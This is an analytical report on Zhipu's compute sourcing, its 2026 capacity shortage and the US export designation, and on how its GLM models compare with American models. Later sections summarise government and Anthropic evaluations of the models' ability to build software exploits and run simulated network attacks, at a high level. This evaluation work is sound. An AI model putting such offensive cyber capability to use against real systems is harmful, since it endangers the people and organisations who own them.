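Zhipu gets most of its computing power from other companies. It owns some machines, but in 2025 it almost stopped adding to them and mostly paid for computing services instead. When demand for its models rose sharply in early 2026, Zhipu ran short of capacity and raised its prices. Its accounts are useful for understanding how it pays for compute, but not for identifying which chips it uses.

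### Owned machines, leased machines and bought services

On a 31 August 2026 call about the half-year results, Zhipu's board secretary, Xiao Lei, said the company got its computing power from its own clusters, leased capacity and purchased services. He said Zhipu used them for every stage of training and for serving customers, according to Eastmoney's *期内亏损收窄 智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争* (2026), a repost of a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai.

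Zhipu can rent computing power by leasing machines or by buying a service. Under a lease, Zhipu controls particular machines for a fixed period. With a service, the supplier keeps control of the machines and Zhipu pays for the work they do.

Zhipu published its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* as Knowledge Atlas Technology, the name it then used on the stock exchange. In it, the company mentions "third-party computing power suppliers" without naming any, and warns that an interruption or price change on their side could hurt its business. All of Zhipu's fixed assets belong to its operations in mainland China, which suggests that any machines it owns or leases are there. Purchased services do not count as fixed assets, so a foreign data centre could have supplied some of them without appearing in these figures.

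Zhipu's next accounts give a rough idea of how many of its chips it could own. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), the company reported that it was running models for customers on more than 100,000 Chinese chips. On 30 June, its property, plant and equipment (everything from servers to office furniture) had a book value of 855 million yuan. Even if all of that were chips, it would come to only 8,550 yuan (about $1,270) per chip, far less than an AI chip normally costs. Depreciation lowers book values, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. Zhipu must therefore have been renting most of these chips, unless it bought them in July or August, after raising about $4 billion by selling new shares.

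### Why capital spending fell in 2025

In the year after the designation, Zhipu's capital spending fell by 84%, from 462 million yuan to 75 million, while its research and development (R&D) expense rose by 45%, from 2,195 million yuan to 3,180 million. These figures alone do not establish that Zhipu could no longer buy chips and had to start renting them.

Zhipu gives a different explanation in the Knowledge Atlas Technology accounts. In 2024 it mostly leased computing equipment, and it counted those leases as capital spending. In 2025 it mostly bought computing services, with some leasing, and service fees do not count as capital spending. By this explanation, Zhipu rented computing power in both years and changed only the type of contract.

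An invented example shows why the type of contract makes such a difference. Suppose Zhipu needs a group of servers for four years and the servers cost 400 million yuan. International accounting rules treat a long contract that gives the customer control of particular machines almost like a purchase:

| Arrangement | Capital spending in the first year | Expense each year |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the servers | 400 million yuan | 100 million in depreciation |
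| Lease the servers for four years | Close to 400 million yuan | About 100 million in depreciation, plus interest |
| Pay for a computing service | None | 100 million or more in fees |

A change from buying to services and a change from leasing to services would look almost the same in the headline figures. In both cases capital spending collapses, the value of equipment falls as old machines depreciate, and the company's bills for services go up. Zhipu's balance sheets show all of this. The figures are in millions of yuan:

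| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 30 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property and equipment | 866 | 656 | 855 |
| Lease liabilities | 671 | 545 | 379 |
| Owed to suppliers for computing services | 269 | 727 | 1,427 |
| Paid in advance for computing services and other things | 127 | 116 | 1,244 |

The lease liabilities support Zhipu's explanation. Zhipu owed 671 million yuan on leases at the end of 2024, so it had clearly been leasing on a large scale, although this figure includes offices as well as data centres. The liabilities then fell as it paid off old leases without signing enough new ones to replace them.

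Zhipu says it changed its approach because its need for compute was growing fast and it wanted flexibility. This is plausible, since a four-year lease on a chip is risky when better chips may arrive in a year, and a company that loses billions of yuan has good reason to spread its payments.

But the designation would have pushed Zhipu in the same direction. Delivering an American server to Zhipu under a lease requires a licence, just as a sale does, while providing a computing service is legally much safer. The timing also fits, since Zhipu's capital spending fell from 54 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 21 million in the second. However, Zhipu kept leasing some equipment after the designation, and an undesignated company could have changed its contracts for purely commercial reasons. The accounts are consistent with the designation having played a part, but they can't show that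 it did.

### How much of the money goes on computing

Zhipu's results announcements do not separate computing fees from the rest of R&D, but they do give the total pay of all employees. Even if every employee had worked in R&D, the rest of the R&D expense must have gone on something other than staff. This gives a minimum for non-staff spending, most of which is probably compute:

| Period | R&D expense (million yuan) | Pay of all employees (million yuan) | Minimum spent on things other than staff |
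|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, full year | 3,180 | 1,363 | 1,817 million (57%) |
| First half of 2025 | 1,595 | 500 | 1,095 million (69%) |
| First half of 2026 | 2,131 | 482 | 1,649 million (77%) |

The full-year minimum is low because Zhipu gave employees a lot of shares in the second half of 2025, many of them to administrators whose pay isn't an R&D expense. The two half-years are a better comparison. Total pay fell slightly between them, so the entire 537 million yuan increase in R&D expense must have come from something other than staff. Zhipu attributes it to model training.

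Compute is also the main cost of serving customers. Zhipu's cost of sales rose from 137 million yuan in 2024 to 428 million in 2025, and the company attributed the increase mainly to computing fees. In the first half of 2026, cost of sales reached 702 million yuan, more than seven times the figure a year earlier.

Putting these numbers together gives a rough idea of how fast Zhipu's computing bill has grown. There are two ways to estimate it, and they agree surprisingly well:

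- Zhipu reports that each yuan it spent on compute in the first half of 2026 brought in about 14 times as much revenue from online services as a year earlier. That revenue grew 28-fold, from 29 million yuan to 825 million, so spending on compute must have about doubled (28 ÷ 14 = 2).
- The minimum for non-staff R&D plus the cost of sales came to 1,191 million yuan in the first half of 2025 and 2,351 million in the first half of 2026, which is also about double.

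The second estimate includes some costs unrelated to compute, so the total of 2.35 billion yuan (about $350 million) is only a rough guide to the half-year computing bill. Cost of sales, which reflects spending on serving customers rather than training models, rose from 8% of the total in the first half of 2025 to 30% a year later.

### What Zhipu tells investors about the designation

Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement* of August 2026 does not mention the Entity List. Its list of main risks, like the one in the 2025 accounts, includes competition, Chinese regulation and reliance on outside suppliers of compute, but not American export controls.

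These announcements deserve more trust than Zhipu's WeChat statement of January 2025, which predicted no material effect. Hong Kong law punishes people who knowingly or recklessly publish materially misleading information that is likely to make investors trade. The accounting firm KPMG also audited the 2025 accounts and reviewed the half-year figures, though a review is less thorough than an audit. KPMG's work covers only the financial statements, not the accompanying claims about chips and efficiency.

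A company also faces more legal risk for what it states than for what it leaves out. Both lists of risks carry a warning that they are incomplete and refer investors to the December 2025 prospectus for the rest. Zhipu also has a reason to keep the details private. If it named its suppliers and their chips, BIS would know what to investigate, and the suppliers might stop doing business with it.

If the designation had stopped a training run or made Zhipu lose a major supplier, investors would have needed to know, and leaving it out would have been hard to defend. The omission is therefore evidence against severe harm. The designation could still have had a moderate effect, such as higher fees, slower chips or a smaller choice of suppliers, which Zhipu could reasonably cover with its general warning about third parties.

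### The first half of 2026

Capital spending jumped to 391 million yuan in the first half of 2026, nearly all of it from the purchase of a company called Beijing Hongzuan, whose property and equipment Zhipu valued at 360 million yuan. Zhipu recorded the deal as a purchase of assets because nearly all the value lay in one asset or a group of similar ones. These could equally be an office building or servers, so the jump does not show that Zhipu had gone back to buying chips. Without this deal, capital spending was about 31 million yuan, and the value of Zhipu's other property and equipment fell by roughly 160 million yuan over the half-year.

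Zhipu also bought 60% of XCore Sigma, which develops AI infrastructure, for 292 million yuan. The purchase makes sense as part of an effort to get more work out of the chips Zhipu already has when it can't easily get more.

The largest change was in advance payments. At the end of 2025 Zhipu had paid suppliers 116 million yuan in advance, apparently mainly for computing services. Six months later it had paid 1,244 million, nearly eleven times as much. Over the same period, the amount it owed for computing services it had already used almost doubled, to 1,427 million yuan. The most likely explanation for this odd combination is that some suppliers have known Zhipu for years and give it credit, while others have capacity that many customers want and can ask for cash up front. Zhipu does not explain the advance payments, but they are what one would expect from a buyer trying to reserve capacity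 in a tight market.

### The shortage from February 2026

Demand was already growing quickly before the shortage. Between June and the end of 2025, use of Zhipu's API, which lets other software call its models, grew about sevenfold. By then, more than 242,000 developers were paying for the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers.

Early in 2026, Zhipu released GLM-5, its new flagship model. Zhipu reports in the Knowledge Atlas Technology accounts that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had all added it to their services within 24 hours. At about the same time, OpenClaw became popular. This open-source software lets a language model carry out long jobs on a user's computer, and such a job can use far more tokens than a chatbot conversation. Zhipu described the result as a "token consumption frenzy" and said that demand for computing power had outstripped supply since February.

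Zhipu raised the price of the Coding Plan by 30% that month and dropped the discount for new customers. By March its API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025, and Zhipu said that demand still exceeded supply. Yet in the same month it launched another subscription, the Claw Plan, for agents that work through long tasks. The plan attracted 100,000 subscribers in two days and 400,000 in 20 days. A company with no spare capacity does not usually seek hundreds of thousands of heavy users, but Zhipu may have thought it more important to win these customers before its rivals did, even if the service suffered for a while.

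According to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*, a Turkish business report on the half-year results, Zhipu acknowledged that shortages at busy times had affected the quality of its service. In August, Zhipu announced that it had made the Coding Plan "available to all users", which suggests that it had previously restricted sign-ups.

Zhipu has presented the price rises mainly as a success. In its accounts for 2025 it argues that customers were recognising the value of better technology and that a company with the best models has "pricing power". This is probably partly true, because customers who saw no difference between GLM and its rivals could have left when the price went up. But a shortage lets a company raise prices even if its models have not improved. GLM-5 and the shortage came at the same time, so the price rises are not evidence of how much each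 contributed.

Some arithmetic on a later model shows how quickly popularity can use up compute. In August 2026 Zhipu tested GLM-5.3-Flash under a false name, Ox-Alpha, on two platforms that programmers use. According to the *Interim Results Announcement*, people put more than 62 trillion tokens through it in six days. The model has 18 billion active parameters, and Zhipu trained it on about 30 trillion tokens. The usual rules of thumb for training and inference give:

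- Training: 6 × (18 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Six days of use: 2 × (18 × 10⁹) × (62 × 10¹²) = 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

By this estimate, less than a week of use took about two thirds as much compute as the main training run. The true figure is probably much lower, because a coding assistant repeatedly sends much of the same text, and the software can reuse its earlier computation on that text. Still, a developer that plans its capacity around training can run out of compute within days if a model becomes popular.

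### Whether the shortage has eased

The shortage had eased by the end of August 2026 but was not over. The clearest sign of improvement is that Zhipu opened the Coding Plan to everyone. Customers' token use on its platform had also grown more than 40-fold since the start of the year, which would have been impossible without far more capacity or much better use of it.

Zhipu credits both added computing capacity and greater efficiency. Ekonomim reported that an executive described the growth in capacity since the start of the year as "very healthy", and the company says its cost per token has fallen by 80%. If that figure is right and applies to all its traffic, 40 times as many tokens would cost eight times as much (40 × 0.2 = 8). A large part of the relief would then have come from efficiency, including Zhipu's work on adapting its models to Chinese chips.

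Revenue figures support the same conclusion. Zhipu's annual recurring revenue, which projects current sales over a year, was $1.6 billion at the end of August. That is about $133 million a month, almost as much as the $142 million of revenue Zhipu recorded in the whole first half of the year. Companies have some freedom in how they calculate annual recurring revenue, so the comparison is loose, but the increase is much too large to come from the definition alone.

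Prices also rose more slowly. The average API price at the end of August was about 101% higher than at the start of the year. If the 83% increase that Zhipu reported in March was calculated on the same basis, the price rose by only about another 10% over the next five months. More capacity could explain the slowdown, but so could the price war among other Chinese developers at the time.

At the end of August, Zhipu was still saying that limited computing resources and the high cost of inference were holding it back. By then it had about 27 billion yuan from the July share sale, nearly 13 times its R&D expense for the half-year, so it was no longer short of cash to pay for compute. But six or seven weeks is very little time to buy servers and get them running. A shortage that lasted well into 2027 would be much stronger evidence of a limited chip supply.

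### Surging demand

The shortage could have been caused by a surge in demand, a lack of chips throughout China, or the designation. The evidence for the surge is by far the strongest. Use grew 40-fold within eight months, and few companies could have prepared for that. Zhipu also dates the shortage to February 2026, when GLM-5 and OpenClaw were bringing in new users. By then the designation had been in force for more than a year and the country-wide chip controls for more than three, so neither can explain why the shortage started when it did.

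Zhipu has an interest in this explanation, because investors would much rather hear that a company has more customers than it can serve than that it can't buy chips. But its revenue figures, which KPMG reviewed, support it. Revenue from online services grew 28-fold in a year, and higher prices account for only a small part of that.

The shortage may also have reduced Zhipu's revenue, since a company that turns customers away or serves them slowly sells less than it could. Zhipu's half-year revenue was about 30% below analysts' expectations, according to *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026), a report in the Singaporean newspaper Zaobao. The analysts may also have been too optimistic about a company with so little history. Investors seem to have worried more about competition than about compute. Zhipu's shares reached their record in June, four months into the shortage, and then fell by about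 60% by the end of August. Zaobao linked the fall to stronger models from rivals such as Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3.

### Scarce chips in China

A surge in demand causes a lasting shortage only if supply can't catch up. Without the country-wide controls, Zhipu's suppliers could have ordered more Nvidia servers and had them running some months later. The controls prevented this, at least without licences, and Chinese chips were the main alternative for new capacity.

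Zaobao, citing Bloomberg, describes limited access to imported advanced chips as a problem for Chinese AI start-ups in general. Zhipu refers to "persistent global supply constraints on compute", which is true but plays down the particular difficulties buyers in China face.

The shortage appears to have affected training as well as service to customers. On the August call, Zhipu co-founder Tang Jie responded to critics who said the company kept its models small and was good only at post-training, the stage in which a developer improves a model that has already learned from its main body of text. According to Eastmoney, Tang replied that with limited compute there was little to gain from blindly adding parameters. Zhipu had built GLM-5.3 by spending a month on further post-training of the base model used for GLM-5.2.

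Tang presented this as the best use of the available resources, and he may be right. Zhipu reports that GLM-5.3 completed over 50% more tasks than GLM-5.2 in the company's own coding test. But a developer with plenty of compute might have done the extra post-training and trained a larger base model at the same time. Zhipu has since started work on a larger base model, so its choice may only have delayed that step.

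### The designation

No direct public evidence shows that the designation caused or worsened the shortage. Zhipu does not mention the designation when explaining its lack of compute, and no press report on the August results attributes the shortage to it. Still, the designation could have worsened the shortage by limiting how fast Zhipu could add capacity.

It could have done so in at least three ways. Any rival that stocked up on H20s in early 2025, when Zhipu could no longer buy them, had a reserve when demand rose a year later. From January 2026, rivals could hope to import H200s, which Zhipu could neither buy nor rent under the same policy. And a supplier might charge Zhipu more than other customers, or refuse to serve it, for fear of trouble with BIS.

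The effect of losing the H20 depended on how easily Zhipu could rent machines that others had bought. If a Chinese cloud company bought H20s in early 2025 and rented them to any paying customer, Zhipu lost little by being unable to buy them itself.

Zhipu's accounts provide only weak evidence on whether suppliers charge it more. Higher charges should reduce its gross margin on online services, which is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing them. That margin rose from 3.3% in 2024 to 18.9% in 2025 and 24.6% in the first half of 2026. But Zhipu was also raising its prices and cutting its costs per token during this time, and either could easily hide a surcharge of 10% or 20%.

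A better test would compare Zhipu with similar Chinese developers that BIS had not designated. If they were just as short of compute in the spring of 2026, the designation could not have added much to the effect of the country-wide controls. If they expanded without much trouble while Zhipu was limiting sign-ups, the designation would be a more likely cause of Zhipu's shortage, although a sudden surge in demand for GLM-5 could produce the same difference.

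## The GLM models released since January 2025 and how they compare with the best American models

Zhipu has released a new flagship model every few months since its designation, even during the compute shortage of 2026. In mid-2026, its best model was roughly four to seven months behind the best American ones in independent tests. Zhipu achieved this with far less compute than the largest American developers use. Training GLM-5, released in February 2026, took about one seventieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI had released seven months earlier.

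### The releases

The table lists the main language models. Context length is how much text, in tokens, a model can take into account at once. Dashes mark unconfirmed figures.

| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B, GLM-Z1-32B | April 2025 | 32 billion | 32 billion | — | — |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 128,000 |
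| GLM-4.6 | September 2025 | — | — | — | — |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | — | — | — | — |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 200,000 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | GLM-5 with more post-training | 200,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | — | 1 million |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | Same base model as GLM-5.2 | 1 million |
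| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | 320 billion | 18 billion | 30 trillion | — |
| GLM-5.4 | November 2026 | Not published at launch | Not published at launch | Not published at launch | 1 million |

Zhipu puts the GLM-5 family at 744 billion parameters, but some sources give slightly higher totals. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, counts 753 billion in the published files of GLM-5.2, and *SparDA* (2026), an outside paper on faster inference, gives 754 billion for GLM-5.1. The difference is about the size of one of GLM-5's 80 layers, so the files probably include an extra layer that Zhipu's figure leaves out.

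Some GLM models also have more than one possible release date. Subscribers had GLM-5.1 in late March, before Zhipu published the weights in April. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### More parameters for the same compute

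GLM-4-32B used all of its 32 billion parameters on every token. GLM-4.5, released three months later, is a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its blocks of parameters, called "experts", for each token. It also uses 32 billion parameters per token, but out of a total of 355 billion, according to its technical report, *GLM-4.5* (2025).

It therefore takes about as much computation per token to train and run as the much smaller April model. But it has eleven times as many parameters in which to store what it learns, which generally makes a model more capable.

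Zhipu went further in the same direction with GLM-5. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report by Zhipu and Tsinghua researchers, describes a model with 256 experts and more than twice the total parameters of GLM-4.5, but only a quarter more active parameters (40 billion). The team also reduced the number of layers, because chips that share a mixture-of-experts model have to exchange data at every layer.

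The design saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and the chips have to hold all of them. At 16 bits per parameter, GLM-5 takes up about 1,490 gigabytes, more than twice what a server with eight H100s can hold. Zhipu trained GLM-5 to stay accurate when its parameters are rounded to 4 bits, which would reduce the total to about 370 gigabytes.

### Sparse attention

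Attention is the step in which a model calculates which earlier tokens matter for the current one. In the standard form, the model compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. This takes a lot of computation for a coding assistant, which may have to keep a large program and a long record of its own work in context.

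GLM-5 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), a method Zhipu adopted from its Chinese rival's published work. A small component called an indexer quickly scores each earlier token, and the model applies full attention only to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At the end of a 128,000-token text, that is 1.6% of the earlier tokens. The total saving is much smaller than this suggests, because the indexer still has to process the whole text. The *GLM-5* paper estimates that DSA cuts attention computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts.

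Zhipu got this saving by converting a base model with ordinary attention, without training a new one from scratch. It warmed up the indexer for 1,000 steps and then trained the model on another 20 billion tokens. The conversion used about 23 billion tokens in total, less than 0.1% of GLM-5's training text, whereas DeepSeek used about 944 billion for its own conversion. On four tests with texts of 128,000 tokens, the converted base model scored higher than the original on two, the same on one and 3.3 points lower on the other.

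The team also modified a model with nine billion parameters to use kinds of attention that need less computation. The simplest one limited half the layers to nearby text and scored 30 points lower on a test of long documents. More carefully designed versions lost fewer points but still missed details that the original model could find.

DSA caused trouble later, during reinforcement learning. When the software that picked the 2,048 tokens gave slightly different results from one run to the next, the model's performance collapsed after a few steps. Zhipu had to switch to a slower version that gave consistent results.

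Two other changes make GLM-5 more efficient to run. It has a third fewer attention "heads" (units that do the comparisons in parallel), and each head is larger, which reduces the computation needed to write each token without increasing the computation needed for training. DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit Nvidia's H800, and the GLM-5 team thought that number was unsuitable for other hardware. GLM-5 also drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together. On Zhipu's private set of prompts, it produced an average of 2.76 tokens per check, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

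### Reinforcement learning with fewer idle chips

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Zhipu relies on this method to teach its models to code. For GLM-5, it built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software projects, along with command-line and difficult search tasks.

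Attempts at long tasks vary a lot in length, so the obvious approach of waiting for every attempt in a batch to finish before updating the model leaves machines idle. In an invented example, eight machines each make one attempt. Seven finish in 10 minutes and the last takes an hour. The machines work for 130 of the 480 machine-minutes available, so they are idle 73% of the time.

Asynchronous reinforcement learning avoids most of this waste. One group of chips keeps generating attempts while another trains on the finished ones. Each attempt still takes the same amount of computation, but the developer gets more attempts from the same chips, which helps a company short of compute.

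The drawback is that some attempts come from an older version of the model, and training on them can push the current version in the wrong direction. The GLM-5 team therefore compares how likely the two versions were to produce each token and limits the influence of tokens where the probabilities differ too much.

According to SemiAnalysis, Zhipu reports that further software changes made GLM-5.3's reinforcement learning more than 2.3 times as fast. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked this figure, but even half that gain would be equivalent to having many more chips.

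### New models from an old base

A developer can give an existing base model new post-training and release it as a new model, without repeating pre-training, the long first stage of training.

Zhipu has built a new model on an earlier one at least twice. TechBriefly (2026) reported at the release of GLM-5.1 that it is a refinement of GLM-5. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Zhipu attributes every gain to post-training in the model card for *GLM-5.3*, the description that comes with the weights.

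The gains were large for two months' work. Zhipu's own score rose from 46.2 to 66.9 on DeepSWE, a coding test, and from 24.4 to 54.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Zhipu writes that the ability to exploit flaws developed faster than it had expected. The GLM-5.2 base must have been capable of much more than its first round of post-training brought out.

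Post-training takes compute, and Zhipu has not published how much it used for GLM-5.3. There is presumably also a limit to how much post-training can improve one base model. GLM-5.4 seems to move back towards larger models. An employee said Zhipu had spent the previous three months increasing model size and its use of a "Loop Transformer", according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). A looped model generally puts each token through the same layers several times, which uses more compute per token but no extra memory for parameters. A mixture of experts makes the opposite trade.

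### How much compute the training took

The rule of thumb for training (six operations per active parameter per token) gives a rough figure for the two models with complete published data:

- GLM-4.5: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (23 × 10¹²) = 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
- GLM-5: 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (28.5 × 10¹²) = 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about 110 times the figure for GLM-4.5, released the same month, and about 73 times the figure for GLM-5.

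It is easier to picture this in chips. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 2,000 of them could have done GLM-5's main training run in about 100 days. A run the size of Grok 4's would have taken the same chips almost 20 years, or needed about 145,000 chips to finish in 100 days. (Zhipu did not necessarily use H100s. They are only a convenient unit.)

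Besides the extra cost of long texts, the formula leaves out three things:

- It ignores post-training. Reinforcement learning is costly because the model has to write out every attempt before it can learn from it.
- It ignores failed runs and experiments. The four kinds of attention that Zhipu tested on its nine-billion-parameter model took about 4 × 10²² FLOP by the same formula, less than 1% of GLM-5's total, but a developer publishes only some of its experiments.
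- It ignores the preparation of data, for which Zhipu used language models to grade candidate documents.

If all this tripled the figure for GLM-5, Grok 4's would still be about 24 times as large. The gap would also remain large if Epoch's estimate were well off.

CSIS thought in 2023 that China already had 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips, so a company that could rent them could have obtained the 2,000 H100s, or their equivalent, needed for these runs. A designation can make chips more expensive and harder to get, but it would have to work almost perfectly to prevent runs this small. It could more plausibly prevent a run as large as Grok 4's, and Zhipu has not published evidence of one.

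### General ability

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. Version 4.0 covered ten tests of skills such as scientific knowledge, coding and working with long documents. According to the *GLM-5* report, GLM-4.7 scored 42 on this version and GLM-5 scored 50, making it the first open-weight model to reach that level. GLM-5.3 scored 60 in August 2026, according to a news report that SemiAnalysis cites.

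These scores show that Zhipu's models improved quickly, but not how they compared with American models, which were improving too. Artificial Analysis also revises its index, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

GDPval-AA, a separate Artificial Analysis test of work tasks from a range of professions, does allow a direct comparison. Zhipu's model card lists scores of 1,769 for GLM-5.3, 1,743 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,730 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If the points work as they do in chess ratings, a lead of 26 means that GLM-5.3 would win about 54% of head-to-head comparisons with Fable 5, so the two models are practically level. Artificial Analysis ran the test, but Zhipu chose to publicise it, and developers naturally prefer tests where they do well.

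Zhipu also trailed on FrontierSWE, another outside test that it publicised, which measures long coding tasks. GLM-5.3 came second to Fable 5, as KrASIA reported, with a score of 78.1 against 88.2.

The most thorough public evaluation of a GLM model is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also put Zhipu on the Entity List, so one might expect any bias to be against the company's models.

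CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models on nine tests and used a statistical model to put the results, along with older ones, on a single scale. On that scale, GLM-5.2's overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The table gives CAISI's scores, in percent, on five of the tests.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
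|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Security puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

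GLM-5.2 looks much further behind on some tests than on others. On the science questions, all four models score so near the maximum that the test can hardly separate them. The gap is wide on PortBench, which is a useful measure because the models are nowhere near a perfect score and CAISI has never published the tasks, so no developer can have trained on them.

PortBench also casts doubt on Zhipu's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored significantly lower on the benchmark than Opus 4.6, which is older than both.

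Some of CAISI's choices could have affected the results. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using a compressed version of the weights that appears to be the one Zhipu serves to customers. To check that this was fair, it reproduced two of Zhipu's published scores. It also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, because a model that refuses a task scores zero on it however capable it is. Ordinary customers can't do that, so they may see a smaller difference on security tasks than CAISI did.

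### Cyber tasks in the British and American tests

The best evidence is on hacking, because governments worry about it and several test for it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of the lag in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could attempt to ones that need over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier.

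In the second kind, a model had to carry out a simulated attack on a company's computer network on its own. The main attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled.

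AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it has far fewer simulated networks. A model may also stall on a network because it doesn't know how to break through the next defence or because it loses track of a long plan, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. The networks have no active defenders, so even the better scores don't mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

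GLM-5.2 was also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, it cost $6.12 per task at Zhipu's advertised prices, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6. The low price doesn't prove that the model uses little compute, because Zhipu could be selling at a loss or on a thin margin, but it is consistent with the company's work on efficiency.

CAISI and AISI used mostly different tests, and both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber ability, which makes a lag of about four months on shorter tasks fairly credible. CAISI soon found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken GLM-5.2 among open models.

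### GLM-5.3 and Claude Mythos Preview

GLM-5.3 is considerably stronger. CAISI assessed it on 17 September 2026 and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic's researchers noted this twelve days later in their own evaluation, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks from start to finish. Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders.

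GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The benchmark uses 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The difference of six could easily be chance, especially since the attempts cover so few separate flaws.

Anthropic also gave GLM-5.3 a random selection of 100 tasks from a private test. The model took full control of the target program in four of them, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had done so in none.

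In other trials, human researchers worked with the models. GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who opened a malicious web page. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned two publicly known flaws into a working attack, which took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing and cost $20.40. These trials show what a skilled person can do with the models, but they are less useful for measuring the lag behind American models because the researchers contributed an unknown share of the work.

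Anthropic has a stake in this comparison. It competes with Zhipu and has argued for tight control over models like these, so a high score for GLM-5.3 helps its case. Its finding that GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are close still seems right, at least on ExploitBench. Zhipu reported an average score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3, and CAISI had measured 57.2 for Mythos Preview. Zhipu's method gives slightly higher scores because it combines what a model achieved over three runs. But its figures for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are only two or three points above CAISI's, so the difference in method can't have raised GLM-5.3's score by much.

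By August, though, Mythos 5 had succeeded Mythos Preview as Anthropic's best model. It scored 78.0 on ExploitBench. In another test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in six hours and Mythos 5 completed 247, Baptista and Chen reported. These figures come from Zhipu, which had no reason to exaggerate its rival's lead.

### Whether the gap has shrunk

The gap on cyber tasks has shrunk. In AISI's unpublished tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the best closed models. By July 2026 the lag was four to seven months. The six-to-ten-month estimate is for the leading open models of the time, which were not necessarily Zhipu's, so it doesn't show how far behind GLM was when BIS designated the company.

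GLM-5.3 fits the newer estimate, roughly matching Mythos Preview on ExploitBench after four months. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

There is no comparable series of measurements for general ability. CAISI's estimate of a six-month gap is a single measurement, and the favourable results for GLM-5.3 come from tests that Zhipu chose to publicise. It is reasonable to guess that this gap has shrunk too, since coding and hacking draw on many of the same skills, but nobody has shown it for GLM.

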